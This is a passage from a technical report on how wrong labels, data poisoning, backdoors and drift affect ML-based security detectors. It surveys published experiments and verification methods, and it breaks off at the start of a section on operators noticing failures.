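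| Backdoor | An attacker adds malicious flows that share one odd property and carry the label "harmless" | The right rule, except when that property is present |

Attackers often use poisoning to plant a backdoor. The last two rows differ in how widely the damage spreads, which matters a lot for testing.

### What wrong labels do to an ideal detector

Let $p$ be the true probability that an item with certain features is malicious. If missed attacks and false alarms are equally bad, an ideal detector flags the item when $p$ exceeds one half. A detector that learns from wrong labels instead estimates $q$, the probability that such an item is labeled "malicious".

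Suppose labels flip at random at the same rate $e$ in both classes. Then

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e, \qquad q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\bigl(p - \tfrac12\bigr)$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, the factor $1-2e$ is positive, so $q$ exceeds one half exactly when $p$ does, and the wrong labels don't change the ideal decision.

The errors do change the detector's confidence. At $e = 0.1$, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82. This matters to a security team that uses a different threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the detector compares $0.8p + 0.1$ with 0.1, so it flags every item that has any chance of being malicious. With a threshold of 0.9, it never flags anything.

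Errors in only one direction do change the decision at one half. If analysts miss a share $r$ of malicious items and label them harmless, but never make the opposite mistake, then

$$q = (1-r)\,p, \qquad q > \tfrac12 \iff p > \frac{1}{2(1-r)}$$

At $r = 0.3$, the detector flags an item only when its true probability of being malicious exceeds 0.71. If analysts miss at least half of all attacks, it flags nothing. Developers who know $r$ can correct for this by lowering the threshold on $q$ to $(1-r)/2$, which is 0.35 here. But they can't learn $r$ from the labels, so somebody has to recheck a sample by hand.

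Both calculations assume that every item in a class has the same chance of a wrong label. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, distinguish these two patterns from instance-dependent noise, where the chance also depends on the item itself. Instance-dependent noise is more realistic, since people and tools make more mistakes on difficult items. If analysts miss 5% of ordinary thefts but 70% of slow ones, $q$ is at most 0.3 for a slow theft. More data of the same kind would only increase the detector's confidence in the wrong answer, and the average error rate would not reveal the problem.

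### Why real detectors do worse

The ideal detector uses the exact value of $q$ for every combination of features, as if it had unlimited examples of each. Real detectors have few examples of attacks. In a training set of 10,000 flows, 100 of them malicious, flipping 1% of the labels at random would on average mislabel one malicious flow as harmless and 99 harmless flows as malicious. Half of the 198 flows labelled malicious would then be harmless.

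A detector can recover from wrong labels only by averaging over similar examples. Suppose every flow of some type is malicious, but one label in five is wrong. A detector that copies the label of the most similar training flow errs 20% of the time. Taking the majority label of the three most similar flows reduces the error rate to 10.4%, and using five reduces it to 5.8%. Flexible models tend to average less. A large neural network can fit every label in its training data, including the wrong ones, and then give wrong verdicts on inputs that resemble the mislabeled examples. A simpler model can't adjust its rule to fit a single wrong label, though many wrong labels that agree with one another will still shift the rule.

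### Where wrong security labels come from

Nobody can label millions of files by hand, so researchers and companies often use antivirus products' verdicts as labels. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) notes frequent reports of labelling errors in malware collected through services such as VirusTotal. The products on VirusTotal often disagree, so whoever builds the training set needs a rule, such as "malicious if at least ten products flag the file". A low threshold labels harmless files as malware if they set off a few false alarms. A high threshold labels new malware as harmless while few products recognise it, which is the one-sided error from the calculation above.

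In the Themida test by Aghakhani and colleagues, more than ten products flagged 564 of the 613 harmless programs, so the ten-product rule would have mislabeled at least 92% of them. These errors are systematic because they fall almost entirely on one kind of file. A majority vote among products would not necessarily help, since the products can share the same mistake.

Damaged records can also produce wrong labels. Islam and colleagues damaged inputs and had several classifiers label them. When census records had missing values, the labels often shifted towards the more common category. In most security data the common category is "harmless", so an automatic labelling tool that reads incomplete records may well miss attacks more often than it labels harmless records as attacks.

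Attackers can influence labels too. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) point out in *Manipulating Machine Learning* that companies update threat detectors with signs of attack collected from online platforms, including VirusTotal, where attackers can submit their own examples. If a detector learns from its users' feedback, a malicious user can gradually mislead it by giving wrong answers.

### One per cent of wrong labels in log data

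In their 2022 comparison of log detectors, Le and Zhang added wrong labels to the HDFS training data and left the test data unchanged. With 1% wrong labels, the F1 score of LogRobust dropped by 37.2% and that of the convolutional network by 36.2%. Both had scored about 0.98, so if the drops are relative, they ended at about 0.62. LogAnomaly fell only from 0.915 to 0.897. With 10% wrong labels, LogRobust scored 0.161 and the convolutional network 0.263.

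It is unclear what the 1% refers to. In one place, Le and Zhang describe changing labels at random for the detectors that learn from both classes. In another, they describe relabelling only anomalies as normal. The training set had 460,048 sequences, of which 13,521 were anomalies, so the possible readings differ enormously:

| Reading of "1%" | Anomalies labelled normal | Normal sequences labelled anomalous |
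|---|---|---|
| 1% of all labels, changed at random | 135 | 4,465 |
| 1% of all labels, anomalies only | 4,600 | 0 |
| 1% of the anomalies | 135 | 0 |

Under the first reading, a quarter of the "anomalous" labels are wrong, while under the second, a third of the anomalies are labelled as normal. The second reading can't hold at 10%, because it would require relabelling 46,000 anomalies, more than the dataset contains. Le and Zhang's explanation of the collapse also favours the first reading. They write that HDFS contains many identical sequences, so labelling some copies of a normal sequence as anomalous could have a large effect.

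This explanation is incomplete, because an ideal detector would be little affected by these errors. If a normal sequence occurs 1,000 times and ten copies are mislabeled, $q$ is only 1%. The way these networks learn must therefore account for much of the loss.

LogAnomaly's small drop does not prove that it handles the same errors better. It learns only from normal sequences, so Le and Zhang had to test it differently, by mixing anomalies into its normal data. Such a detector is never trained on normal sequences mislabeled as anomalous. Le and Zhang attribute LogAnomaly's small drop to its use of event counts alongside event order, but they also found that wrong labels affected DeepLog, which doesn't use those counts, less than they affected the classifiers.

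The newer detector *LogCDM* combines both ways of learning. It first learns to predict events in normal sequences, then uses a smaller labelled set to learn how to combine three warning signals. These are its F1 scores:

| Wrong labels in the smaller set | HDFS | BGL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.870 |
| 1% | 0.955 | 0.825 |
| 5% | 0.910 | 0.775 |

Its developers contrast the loss at 1% with LogRobust's 37%. They attribute the difference to the first stage and to label smoothing, a training technique that treats every label as slightly less than certain. However, they kept the first stage's data clean and put wrong labels only in the second stage, which for HDFS used about 60,000 of the roughly 400,000 training sequences. They also took LogRobust's figure from Le and Zhang rather than repeating the experiment. The comparison makes it plausible that the two-stage design helps, but it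 doesn't show by how much.

### What the drug-dosage study measured

As an example of poisoning, Taddeo and colleagues write that attackers who added 8% of erroneous data to an AI system for drug dosage could change the doses of half the patients by 75.06%. Both percentages appear in the study by Jagielski and colleagues, but that study measured something narrower than this description suggests.

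The drug is warfarin, which prevents blood clots. Jagielski and colleagues took 1,400 patient records from a public dataset and used linear regression, which predicts a weekly dose as a weighted sum of a patient's characteristics. They then simulated an attacker who adds records to the training data. The attacker can choose each added patient's characteristics and dose freely, as long as the values stay within the range of the genuine data. The attack is an optimisation problem inside another one:

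$$\max_{D_p}\; W\bigl(D',\, \theta_p\bigr) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_p = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L\bigl(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\ \theta\bigr)$$

On the right, the developers train the model as usual, choosing the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the error $L$ on the genuine records $D_{\text{tr}}$ and the added ones $D_p$. On the left, the attacker chooses $D_p$ to make the resulting model's error $W$ on genuine records $D'$ as large as possible. The attacker starts by copying random genuine records and moving each copy's dose to the opposite end of the range, then adjusts one record at a time and retrains the model until the error stops growing.

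For each patient, Jagielski and colleagues compared the dose the model predicted before and after poisoning. When added records made up 8% of the training data, the predicted dose changed by 75.06% "for half of patients". This is almost certainly a median, meaning that half the patients had a change at least that large, because the study gives its detailed results as percentiles. Those results are for 20% poisoning, where the median change was 139% or 151%, depending on the type of regression. The study doesn't name the type used for the 75.06% figure. The median dose before poisoning was 30 mg a week, so a 75% change would make it 7.5 or 52.5 mg.

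No patient received these doses. The figure also compares two predictions, so it measures how much the prediction changed, not how far the poisoned model was from the right dose. Most importantly, the attacker chose all the added records to push the model the same way, whereas typing mistakes point in different directions and partly cancel out. The result is good evidence that a small amount of poisoning can do great harm to an undefended linear model, but it is almost no evidence about a hospital where 8% of the records contain accidental mistakes.

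In the main experiments, the attacker knew the training data. Jagielski and colleagues also built the added records from a substitute dataset and used them against the original model. On the warfarin data, the resulting error was 1.09 to 1.30 times the error from the original attack, so keeping the training data secret would have been little protection.

### Why a backdoored model passes an ordinary test

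The warfarin attack made predictions worse for most patients, so a test on reliable data would expose it. A backdoor is much harder to find. In an example from Taddeo and colleagues, an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to the training data and labels them as speed-limit signs. The model still recognises ordinary stop signs and makes errors only when the sticker is present.

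Suppose an attacker does the same to the network detector, using malicious connections that last exactly 7.77 seconds and contain 333 packets. The detector now flags 95% of ordinary malicious flows but only 2% of those with the trigger. If $\tau$ is the share of malicious test flows that contain the trigger, the measured detection rate is

$$D = (1-\tau)\times 95\% + \tau \times 2\%$$

An ordinary test set doesn't contain the trigger, so $\tau$ is zero and the detector catches 95% of malicious flows, as it would without the backdoor. Even if one of 100 malicious test flows contained the trigger, the expected detection rate would be about 94%, and the drop could be mistaken for random variation.

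Random noise and packet loss are unlikely to produce the trigger either. Duration and packet count alone have 3.6 billion possible combinations if durations of up to an hour are recorded in hundredths of a second and there are up to 10,000 packets. The tester also doesn't know which features to try.

The problem is worse if the developers take the test set from the same poisoned collection. Some flows in the test set then contain the trigger but are labelled "harmless", so the detector's wrong verdicts on them count as correct. Systematic mislabelling has the same effect, so developers need test labels from a different source from the training labels. Those labels would expose the mistake about Themida, but they would reveal a backdoor only if the test data contained the trigger.

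An attack can also be hard to notice while it is happening. Taddeo and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker may change the system's behaviour only slightly. Besides constant monitoring, they want suppliers of critical systems to collect and check training data themselves. This would close some routes for poisoning, though they accept it would not stop every attack.

### Finding bad data and training despite it

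One defense is to remove suspicious examples from the training data. Jagielski and colleagues developed a method called TRIM that does this for linear regression. It fits a model to a random selection of the training records, keeps the records closest to that model's predictions, fits a new model to those, and repeats until the error stops changing. Against the strongest attacks in the study, the final model's error was usually within 1% of the error of a model trained on clean data.

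Older methods designed for random outliers did far worse. On poisoned house-price data, Huber regression had more than three times the error of an undefended model. An attacker can choose records that each look ordinary but together mislead the model. Another method trains the model with and without each example and rejects the examples that make it worse. It had some success with spam filters, where a single email containing a whole dictionary can do noticeable damage, but it fails when each bad record has only a small effect.

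TRIM also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let $\alpha$ be the number of added records divided by the number $n$ of genuine ones. For plain linear regression, the best solution to TRIM's problem satisfies

$$\text{error on some } (1-\alpha)\,n \text{ genuine records} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \times \text{error of the clean model}$$

With one added record for every five genuine ones, the limit is 1.25 times the clean error. But TRIM may stop at a solution that isn't the best. The guarantee also leaves out a share $\alpha$ of the genuine records, and these may belong to the patients with the most unusual needs.

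TRIM also needs to know how many records the attacker added. If the developers overestimate the number, it discards genuine records that fit the general pattern poorly, which in security could include the only examples of a rare attack. Jagielski and colleagues optimised their attacks against undefended models. They left attacks on chosen inputs to later work, so their results don't show that trimming removes a backdoor. Trimming could easily fail to remove one, because a flexible model can fit the trigger examples almost perfectly, which would make them look like the most trustworthy records in the set. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) studied warfarin dosing again, with 2% of the data poisoned, and found that a related defence, iTrim, significantly reduced the number of patients with an unacceptable predicted dose.

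Other methods keep all the data but give less weight to doubtful labels. Co-Teaching trains two networks side by side, and each selects the examples with the most believable labels for the other. DivideMix separates labels that are probably right from those that are probably wrong and replaces the latter with its own guesses. Islam and colleagues compared both with ordinary training on small photographs in ten categories, using labels from imperfect classifiers. These are the accuracies on correctly labelled test images:

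| Wrong training labels | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

Co-Teaching scored one to three points higher than ordinary training, while DivideMix scored lower at every noise level, by 15 points at the lowest level. DivideMix's poor results may be partly due to how Islam and colleagues configured it. Ordinary training reached 63% with nearly half the labels wrong because there were ten categories, so the right label could still be the most common one for a given kind of picture. With two categories, as in most security detectors, random flips at that rate would leave almost nothing to learn from. Islam and colleagues also report that wrong labels produced by damaging the images can make both methods fail in ways that a similar share of wrong labels from weak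 classifiers does not. A method's score at one noise rate therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will handle a different pattern of errors. None of these tests used security data, where rare attacks and wrong labels can both look like outliers.

Developers can also avoid using labelled anomalies, but the detector can perform worse as a result. LogCDM scored 0.860 on HDFS and 0.390 on BGL after its first stage, which uses only normal sequences. The complete detector did much better, even when 5% of the labels in the second stage were wrong.

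The same experiments suggest that a small set of correct labels can work as well as a large set that contains errors. On BGL, LogCDM scored 0.775 both with 5,000 labelled sequences, 5% of them wrong, and with about 330 correctly labelled ones. On HDFS, it scored 0.965 with about 4,000 correct labels and 0.955 with 60,000 labels, 1% of them wrong. An analyst who has time to check only a few hundred records may therefore improve the model more by labelling those carefully than by approving thousands of automatic labels.

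## Can robustness be established without testing every possible error?

Each test described so far used chosen errors, and a detector that passes may still fail on an error that nobody tried. Taddeo and colleagues argue that assessing a system's robustness requires testing every possible perturbation of its inputs, and that there are usually far too many to test. Their example is image classification, where pixel changes too small to see can make a system misidentify an object with high confidence. They call the assessment "often a computationally intractable problem", meaning that it would take impossibly long to compute, and they expect tests during development to reveal little about robustness in use.

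Testing every possible error can take far too long, even for a single input. Suppose a detector reads 20 features of each network flow, and a fault can give each feature any of ten wrong values. If all 20 features are wrong, a single flow has $10^{20}$ possible damaged versions. A computer that tested a million versions a second would need about three million years for that one flow.

But the total depends heavily on what the fault can change. If at most three of the 20 features can be wrong at once, the flow has only 1,159,200 damaged versions, and the same computer can test them all in just over a second. Engineers can therefore test every possible error when they can justify a tight limit on the errors. When they can't, they can test a random sample or try to prove mathematically that no error within some limit changes the verdict.

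### What a random sample can show

Suppose a detector fails on a share $p$ of all damaged flows. It passes $n$ independent random tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Testers want a detector with too high a failure rate to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so they need

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If a detector passes 2,995 tests without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%, because a detector with a higher rate would pass them all less than one time in twenty.

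The formula does not include the number of possible errors, so the same 2,995 tests are enough whether a flow has a thousand damaged versions or $10^{20}$. The number of tests needed is roughly three divided by the failure-rate limit, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million tests. The computer that needed three million years to test every version could run these in about three seconds.

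The tests have to be independent, so testers must draw a new flow and a new error each time. Damaging one flow in 2,995 ways shows only how the detector handles that flow. If testers plan to accept one failure, they need about 4,740 tests instead of 2,995 to support the same claim. Repeated attempts also weaken the result. Suppose developers build 20 versions of a detector, each with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and run a separate set of 2,995 tests on each. There is a 64% chance that at least one version passes, and reporting only that version would be misleading.

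A low failure rate can still mean many failures. If a network has a million damaged records a day, a failure rate just under 0.1% could produce almost 1,000 wrong verdicts daily.

The result also applies only to the errors that the testers sampled. If they deleted packets one at a time but the real sensor loses them in bursts, the tests don't show how the detector handles bursts. An attacker can also choose errors deliberately instead of sampling them at random. If one in a million of the $10^{20}$ damaged versions fools the detector, the detector still has a 99.7% chance of passing all 2,995 random tests, yet an attacker has $10^{14}$ versions that would work and needs only one.

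### Proving a verdict for one input

A proof can cover the attacker's choices too. The usual aim is local robustness. A detector $f$ is locally robust at an input $x$ if no input within a distance $\varepsilon$ gets a different verdict:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

Interval analysis is a simple way to prove this. Instead of running the detector on one value per feature, the engineer runs it on the whole range of values that an error could produce, and calculates the range of possible scores. Take a very small detector with two features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the score

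$$s = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.25$$

It flags a flow if $s$ is positive. Many neural networks consist of units like these two, which pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. At $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, the score is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.25 = 0.35, so the detector flags the flow. Now suppose that each feature may be wrong by up to 0.05, or by up to 0.15:

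| Quantity | Errors up to 0.05 | Errors up to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| $x_2$ | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| $\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Score | 0.15 to 0.55 | −0.05 to 0.95 |

With errors up to 0.05, the score can't fall below 0.15, so the detector flags every flow in the range. Showing this takes only a few additions and subtractions, even though the range contains infinitely many inputs.

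With errors up to 0.15, the result is inconclusive. The calculated range includes negative scores, but the true minimum is 0.05. The range is too wide because interval analysis treats the two units separately. The first unit reaches its lowest value of 0.2 when $x_1$ is 0.65 and $x_2$ is 0.45. With the same $x_1$, the second reaches zero only if $x_2$ is 0.35 or less. Interval analysis adds the two lowest values although no single flow has both. In this example, it can prove the verdict safe only for errors below 0.125, although the verdict is safe for all errors below 0.175. In a network with many layers, this excess width can build up until the range is useless.

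### Exact solvers and why they slow down

An exact solver avoids the overestimate by considering the possible states of the units one case at a time. With errors up to 0.15, $x_1 - x_2$ is always positive, so only the second unit can be on or off:

- If $x_1 + x_2$ is at most 1, the second unit gives zero and the score is $x_1 - x_2 - 0.25$. Since $x_2$ is at most $1 - x_1$, the score is at least $2x_1 - 1.25$.
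- If $x_1 + x_2$ is more than 1, both units are on and the score is exactly $2x_1 - 1.25$.

As $x_1$ is at least 0.65, the score is at least 0.05 in both cases, which proves the verdict.

Solvers automate this reasoning in different ways. Some combine logic with arithmetic, while others give each unit a yes-or-no variable and solve the resulting optimisation problem. Branch-and-bound solvers start with rough limits and divide the problem wherever those limits are inconclusive. In this example, cutting the range of $x_2$ into seven equal slices would be enough for interval analysis to prove every slice. According to Flood, branch-and-bound verifiers give up some precision to handle larger networks.

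Two units have at most four combinations of on and off, but 300 units can have as many as $2^{300}$. Good solvers rule out most combinations without examining them, but not always. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple requirements for networks of such units is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But for every known method of finding a counterexample or ruling one out, the time needed grows explosively in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can avoid this.

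Flood measured how this affects intrusion detectors by checking the same requirement on eight networks. The check took 41 seconds on the smallest network, which has about 44,000 parameters, and almost five and a half hours on the largest, which has 2.8 million. That is 480 times as long for 65 times as many parameters. Flood kept the networks to four hidden layers because adding layers makes the time grow exponentially. The largest models in the verification competitions that Flood cites have about 12 million parameters, and the log detector built on Llama2-7B, described earlier, has nearly 600 times as many.

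### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for larger models because it doesn't look inside them. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common verdict. Moving the original input slightly changes the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote can shift only by a limited amount. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the detector flags a share $p$ of the noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, the majority verdict stays the same for every change smaller than

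$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For instance, if $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the detector flags 90% of the copies, the verdict is safe for changes smaller than about 0.128, measured as a straight-line distance.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original model. It is also probabilistic, because the system has to estimate $p$ from a sample. Every verdict takes many runs of the model, which could be too slow on a busy network.

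The noise also has to suit the data. When Flood applied BARS, a smoothing method made for intrusion detectors, to a detector whose features all lie between 0 and 1, the method calculated safe distances greater than 1. The noise mostly pushed features below zero. When the software moved them back into the valid range, the noise no longer changed any verdict, so the detector looked safe against everything. Flood accepts that BARS works in more general settings, but this case shows that a certificate can be meaningless when its definition of a small change doesn't fit the data.

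### Why no useful detector is robust everywhere

Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proved that local robustness cannot be proved for every possible input at once for any detector that uses both verdicts. The proof assumes that the safe distance is the same everywhere and that any realistic input can be gradually changed into any other while remaining realistic throughout.

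Any flow that the detector flags can be connected to one that it doesn't by a chain of flows, each within the safe distance of the next. If the detector were robust at every flow in the chain, it would have to flag them all, including the last, which it doesn't. So it can't be robust at every flow. In the small example with $x_2$ fixed at 0.3, the verdict changes at $x_1 = 0.55$. The detector flags a flow at 0.57, but an error of 0.05 would make it miss the flow. Only a detector that never changes its verdict, like the one that labels everything harmless, is robust at every flow.

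The theorem sets no numerical limit, so a detector could still be locally robust for 99.9% of the flows on a real network. It also doesn't apply if harmless and malicious inputs form separate groups with a wide enough gap between them. Such a gap is plausible for some tasks, but in security an attacker can try to fill it by changing an attack little by little.

Hornischer also considers weaker definitions. One lets the safe distance shrink near the border between verdicts. This is too weak, because a typical neural network meets it however badly it was trained. Another, which Hornischer finds promising, requires only that most nearby inputs get the same verdict. It resembles the limit on the probability of failure described earlier and shares its weakness against an attacker who looks for the exceptions.

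### Properties that hold for every input

Developers can instead prove a more modest property that holds for every input. This matters in security because a local proof covers only inputs close to the ones someone checked. Traffic changes after deployment, and attackers can choose inputs far from any that were checked.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, define several such properties. Monotonicity requires that raising a suspicious feature never lowers the score:

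$$x_j \le x'_j \ \text{ and } \ x_i = x'_i \text{ for all } i \ne j \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F(x) \le F(x')$$

One of their classifiers detects cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such sites often run many background tasks, called web workers. Under monotonicity, an attacker can't make a site look safer by adding workers.

Another property, high confidence, concerns features that an attacker can change cheaply. If a classifier is at least 98% confident that an account sends spam, changing any one cheap feature must not make the account pass as genuine. The property doesn't apply near the border between the two classes, where the classifier is less confident, so it doesn't conflict with Hornischer's theorem. To decide which features are cheap, Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum.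 Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average and those with longer names $298, so the researchers treated name length as cheap to change only for the longer names.

Chen and colleagues use a classifier made of rules, each of which adds a number to the score when its conditions hold. A solver searches for a pair of inputs that breaks a property. If it finds one, the software retrains the classifier to remove that violation. This repeats until the solver proves that no violation is left. The procedure could also fail, but they obtained a classifier in every experiment they report.

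The cost varied with the dataset:

| Task | Properties proved together | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Median training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking sites | 4 | 100% → 100% | 0.2% → 3.2% | 25 minutes |
| Twitter spam accounts | 5 | 87.0% → 81.6% | 2.3% → 2.4% | 29 hours |
| Twitter spam links | 1 | 99.0% → 92.9–97.6% | 1.5% → 2.8–5.4% | 3 days |

The arrows compare an ordinary model with the verified one, and the last row gives the range across four classifiers. Training an ordinary tree-based model took about a minute. Chen and colleagues call the effect on performance modest, which is fair for the spam accounts. For cryptojacking, though, false alarms rose sixteenfold, so a company that checked 10,000 harmless websites would get about 320 false alarms instead of 20.

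Still, the proofs have advantages over simpler measures. Leaving out the cheap features would also stop attackers from exploiting them, but a spam-link classifier of the same size without those features detected only 79.9% of malicious links, compared with 97.6% for the version with the high-confidence property. Chen and colleagues also trained neural networks against simulated attacks on the same properties. Attacks still found violations in every one of these networks on the spam-link data and in most of them on the other two datasets. Where an attack found no violation, they recorded the result as unknown, because a stronger attack might have succeeded.

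The protection a proved property gives depends on its details. For spam accounts, the stability property lets a change to one cheap feature move the score by up to 8 units. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, that is enough to take a classifier from 98% confidence that an account is spam to below 2%. The classifier that Chen and colleagues trained only for stability failed the high-confidence property. The high-confidence property covers changes to only one cheap feature, so it does not cover a spammer who changes both the number of tweets and the share of tweets with links. A further property covers some combinations of this kind, but not an attacker who changes enough cheap features at once.

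### Guarantees for network intrusion detectors

Flood extended this approach to network traffic by writing rules about what attacks and ordinary connections look like. The detector is a small neural network that reads the sizes, timing, directions and control flags of a connection's first packets, as well as the time since the same two machines last connected. One rule covers well-formed web connections whose packet sizes and timing stay within set limits. The detector must label every such connection harmless if enough time has passed since the previous one, and must flag those that follow one another too quickly, as in a denial-of-service attack. A timing error can't change the verdict as long as the damaged record still meets the same rule's conditions.

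Ordinary training didn't produce a detector that obeyed such rules. Even for simple port scans, the solver could verify none of them. Flood therefore generated extra training examples within the rules' limits, concentrating on those that the network got wrong. After this training, the solver could prove the rules, and the detectors also did much better on traffic from other sources. These are the F1 scores of detectors that learned only from denial-of-service attacks and harmless traffic in CIC-IDS2017:

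| Attacks in the test | Ordinary training | Training with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Denial of service, generated by Flood | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Password guessing over SSH, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Password guessing over FTP, generated by Flood | 0.49 | 0.89 |

Accuracy on the training data, however, fell from above 99% to between 88% and 96%. Flood argues that the higher figure reflected overfitting, meaning that the model had learned peculiarities of one dataset, and the test results support this. The improvement came from the knowledge in the rules rather than from robustness itself. When Flood trained a detector to be locally robust around each training flow and verified that it was, its F1 on denial-of-service traffic from another source was only 0.58.

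The guarantees cover much less traffic than a reader might infer from the scores. For denial of service, the proved rules apply to 83% of the malicious test flows but only 2% of the harmless ones, so there is no guarantee against false alarms on the other 98%. Flood also leaves out possible cases to keep the proofs manageable. Ten packets can travel in 1,024 combinations of directions, but the rules for these attacks include only four, which account for about 60% of the malicious training flows.

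Writing the rules also took human judgement. When the solver found a violation, Flood checked whether real traffic could produce it. Some rules needed more than 40 rounds of correction. A typical mistake was forgetting that a duration can't be negative.

A rule can also be wrong for damaged data. One of Flood's rules requires the detector to flag any connection that does not begin with a proper handshake, the short exchange that opens a connection. If a sensor misses the first packet of a harmless web connection, the record will lack a complete handshake, and a detector that provably obeys the rule would certainly raise a false alarm. The mathematics would still be correct, but the rule was written to describe attacks and doesn't account for faulty sensors.

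Failed proofs can also be useful because they provide examples of what goes wrong. Flood used a solver to look for ways to disguise a database attack, using only changes an attacker could make, such as delaying packets or adding padding. Delays fooled the detector most easily. Padding had to be much larger to work, and changing unimportant control flags never worked. The search took about 12 hours per flow on a laptop and applies only to that detector, but it shows the detector's developers what to fix first.

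### How much of the intractability claim survives

Sampling can put an upper bound on the rate of random failures however many errors are possible, and a proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. The number of possible errors is therefore a poor reason to call the assessment intractable. Chen and colleagues proved their properties for classifiers with 7 to 25 features, two years after Taddeo and colleagues argued that it was.

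The result by Katz and colleagues is a better reason, because it concerns the difficulty of the problem and not just the number of cases. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out proofs for particular networks, such as Flood's detectors. Going by the figures Flood reports, exact proof is still impractical for the much larger language models that read logs or inspect code, so the word "often" in Taddeo and colleagues' claim is justified for models of that size.

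They also say that nobody can foresee every erroneous input. Neither sampling nor proof solves this problem, because someone has to specify the errors before a tester can sample them or a solver can rule out their effects. A proof for errors of up to 15% of a feature's range doesn't cover the far larger error that can occur when a parser reads milliseconds as seconds. The proof also doesn't show whether the original verdict was right, so it can guarantee that a detector will keep missing the same attack. Even a complete proof for altered versions of known attacks would not have helped XGBoost catch the unfamiliar attacks it missed in Zaro's study.

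## Do test results hold in use, and what do standards and law require?

A test or proof covers one detector, data from one period, and a chosen set of errors. A company then runs the detector for months or years while its traffic, sensors and attackers change. Taddeo and colleagues claimed in 2019 that assessments of AI systems during design and development are only partly, if at all, "indicative of their actual robustness once deployed". One reason they give is that a system's robustness depends as much on what it encounters after deployment as on its design and training.

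This claim is too strong when conditions stay the same. If a sensor loses packets in the same pattern as in the test, and the traffic hasn't changed, a failure rate measured by random sampling should also hold in use. The value of a test therefore depends on how quickly conditions change.

### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the data that a deployed system receives. For example, staff might start making video calls, which makes long flows common. Attackers might switch from copying files in one burst to copying them slowly, so a kind of flow that used to be harmless is now often malicious. The share of malicious traffic might rise, even though harmless and malicious flows each look the same as before.

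Mistakes on drifted records are strictly failures of generalisation, since the records are correct, but drift also makes a robustness score out of date. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks when records are clean and 93% when the sensor loses packets. If new attack methods reduce the clean-record rate to 70% a year later, the old test doesn't show whether packet loss still lowers the rate by two percentage points or now lowers it by twenty. Retraining the detector on recent traffic may restore the 95%, but the developers have to repeat the packet-loss test because retraining changes the detector.

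In 2019, Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues published TESSERACT, a method for measuring how malware classifiers age. Researchers had usually split their files into training and test sets at random, so a classifier could learn from files newer than the ones it had to judge. TESSERACT has three rules:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- The harmless and malicious files in each test period must come from the same period. Otherwise a classifier can tell them apart by signs of their age.
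- The test set must contain a realistic share of malware.

The method also summarises performance over $N$ test periods as the area under a curve:

$$AUT(f, N) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k) + f(k+1)}{2}$$

Here $f(k)$ is the score in period $k$, for example F1. If a classifier scores 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40 in four successive periods, its AUT is 0.70. A classifier that scores 0.70 in every period has the same AUT but would be the better choice for the fifth period, so a report should include the curve as well as the AUT.

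Pendlebury and colleagues applied the rules to about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. With random splits into training and test data, two well-known classifiers had F1 scores of roughly 0.9 and 0.8. When trained on the first year and tested on the next two, they scored below 0.6 and around 0.3. The apps and classifiers are old, but the experiment shows how much a random split can overstate performance in use.

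Newer measurements support this. In the 2025 study by Hadadi and colleagues, the real Spark upgrade reduced log detectors' performance more than artificial rewording did. In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026), the detector that counts templates scored higher than the other detector in one test period and far lower in the next. Both detectors' scores fell between the periods even though the share of anomalies grew, which normally raises average precision. Anomalies and normal lines must therefore have become harder to tell apart.

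Zaro's 2026 experiment comes closest to measuring robustness itself over time, because splitting the data by time also lowered the convolutional network's detection rate on altered attacks. The whole recording covers only one working week, though. These 2025 and 2026 studies are good evidence that time order matters, but because they use stored recordings, some many years old, they provide little evidence of how fast a current detector loses robustness on a company's network.

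### Why operators may not notice

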